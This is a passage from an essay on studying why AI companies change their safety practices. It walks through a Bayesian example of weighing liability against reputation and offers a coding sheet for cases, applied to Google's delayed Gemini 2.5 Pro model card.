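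The fossil fuel precedent is similar, but the documents became public in a different way. Exxon's scientists studied and modelled global warming in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but the company later stressed uncertainty in public. Journalists revealed much of this in 2015, using archives and interviews with former employees. AI researchers shouldn't wait for a court case before they collect documents and talk to former employees.

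*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on consumer products and energy to argue that governments should use the industry's expertise but verify its safety claims independently. A company's own files are valuable for the same reason, since its staff usually know about a problem first.

For AI companies, the most useful documents would be dated discussions of a particular decision, such as whether OpenAI should publish a loss-of-control tier for Astra. If managers mostly asked what a plaintiff could do with the tier, liability mattered. Drafts that changed with the day's headlines would suggest concern about reputation, and forecasts of lost sales would suggest commercial incentive. An engineer's message saying that no test could support the tier would be evidence of a technical limit. Evidence that the company agreed with the critic would be most convincing in messages sent before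 the critic complained, or in messages where someone argued for the change and accepted a delay to get it.

Documents can mislead too. Employees who expect a subpoena write more carefully or switch to phone calls, and tobacco companies routed sensitive research through lawyers so they could claim legal privilege. Lawyers for each side also pick the most dramatic message out of millions. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the decision and the date range first, then reading everything they can get from that period. They will still learn most about companies that have been sued, which may behave worse than others or may just be better known.

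### Updating on a quiet change

Most evidence will shift the odds between the explanations without settling which is right, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a company changes its practice after a critic complains, but makes no announcement and admits nothing. Liability and reputation initially seem equally likely to be the reason, so the odds are 1 to 1.

Assume that a company worried about liability would respond in this way 30% of the time, and one worried about its reputation 10% of the time, since it would usually want credit for the fix. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods:

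odds = 1 × (0.30 ÷ 0.10) = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 give liability a probability of 75%.

The answer depends heavily on the two guesses:

| Assumption | If liability is the reason | If reputation is the reason | Probability of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Embarrassed companies often fix things quietly so that the story dies | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Lawyers often block even quiet fixes, fearing that they look like a confession | 10% | 10% | 50% |
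| Both of the above | 10% | 25% | 29% |

American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so lawyers have less reason to block quiet fixes than the third row implies. The second row is more plausible. Someone who knows how a particular company usually handles bad press could make much better guesses than these.

When a company fixes a problem quietly, its failure to admit anything adds almost no information, because a company that announces nothing has hardly any occasion to admit anything. Counting both would therefore be a mistake. If a quiet fix is twice as likely under liability as under reputation, it raises the probability of liability from 50% to 67%. Treating the missing admission as separate evidence, 1.6 times as likely under liability, would wrongly raise that to 76%.

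Leaving out an explanation can also mislead. A company that agreed with its critic might fix the fault and see no need to talk about it. If companies that agree do this 20% of the time, and all three explanations start out equally likely, adding agreement to the list lowers the probability of liability from 75% to 50% for the same behaviour. Agreement then has a probability of 33% and reputation 17%.

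### A coding sheet for new cases

Researchers could compare many ordinary cases with the few famous ones by recording them all on the same form. They should start from a complete list, such as every complaint a watchdog filed in a year, to avoid choosing only dramatic cases. Two people should fill in each form separately and record the facts before they discuss motives.

Coders will make some judgments less reliably than others. In the Hugging Face study, two people classifying repository descriptions agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.91 on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 means full agreement. For discussions, the score was 0.79. The language models Zhu used as second coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed but poorly on whether the company had announced the change fully or in part. The form therefore uses broad categories, and coders should attach a quotation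 or a link to each entry.

The last column applies it to the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Item | What to record | Google in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One specific act or omission, with its date | No model card at release on 25 March |
| Critics | Who complained, and when | Journalists and a think tank in April; UK parliamentarians in August |
| Legal force | None, can sue, or can give orders | None |
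| Other pressures | Laws, lawsuits, big sales and scandals within 90 days | Competition to release models quickly |
| Cost of fixing it | Low, medium or high, with reasons | Low: Google wrote the missing pages within five weeks |
| Ability | Whether a rival already does it | Yes, though OpenAI was also late with some reports |
| Response | Any of the six types, each with a date | Dispute by day 9, disclosure on day 22 |
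| Admission | Full, partial or none | None |
| Announcement | Public, partial or silent | Public |
| Reach | Less than the critic asked, the same, or more | Less: testers named, but no timetable for later reports |
| Company's reason | Its own words, kept apart from the coder's view | The release was "experimental" |
| Private position | Letters, lobbying records or internal documents | Unknown |
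| Later practice | Checks after 6, 12 and 24 months | Mixed: a card on launch day for Gemini 3.1 Pro, no new evaluations published with a Deep Think update |
| Likelihoods | How often each explanation would produce this response | To be estimated by each coder alone |
| Best explanation | One, several or "can't tell" | Commercial incentive for the delay, with moderate confidence |

"Can't tell" should be a common entry, especially while the private position is unknown. If a later check shows that the company has dropped the new practice, the coders should add this and the date but leave the earlier entries unchanged, because how long a change lasted is evidence about the motive.
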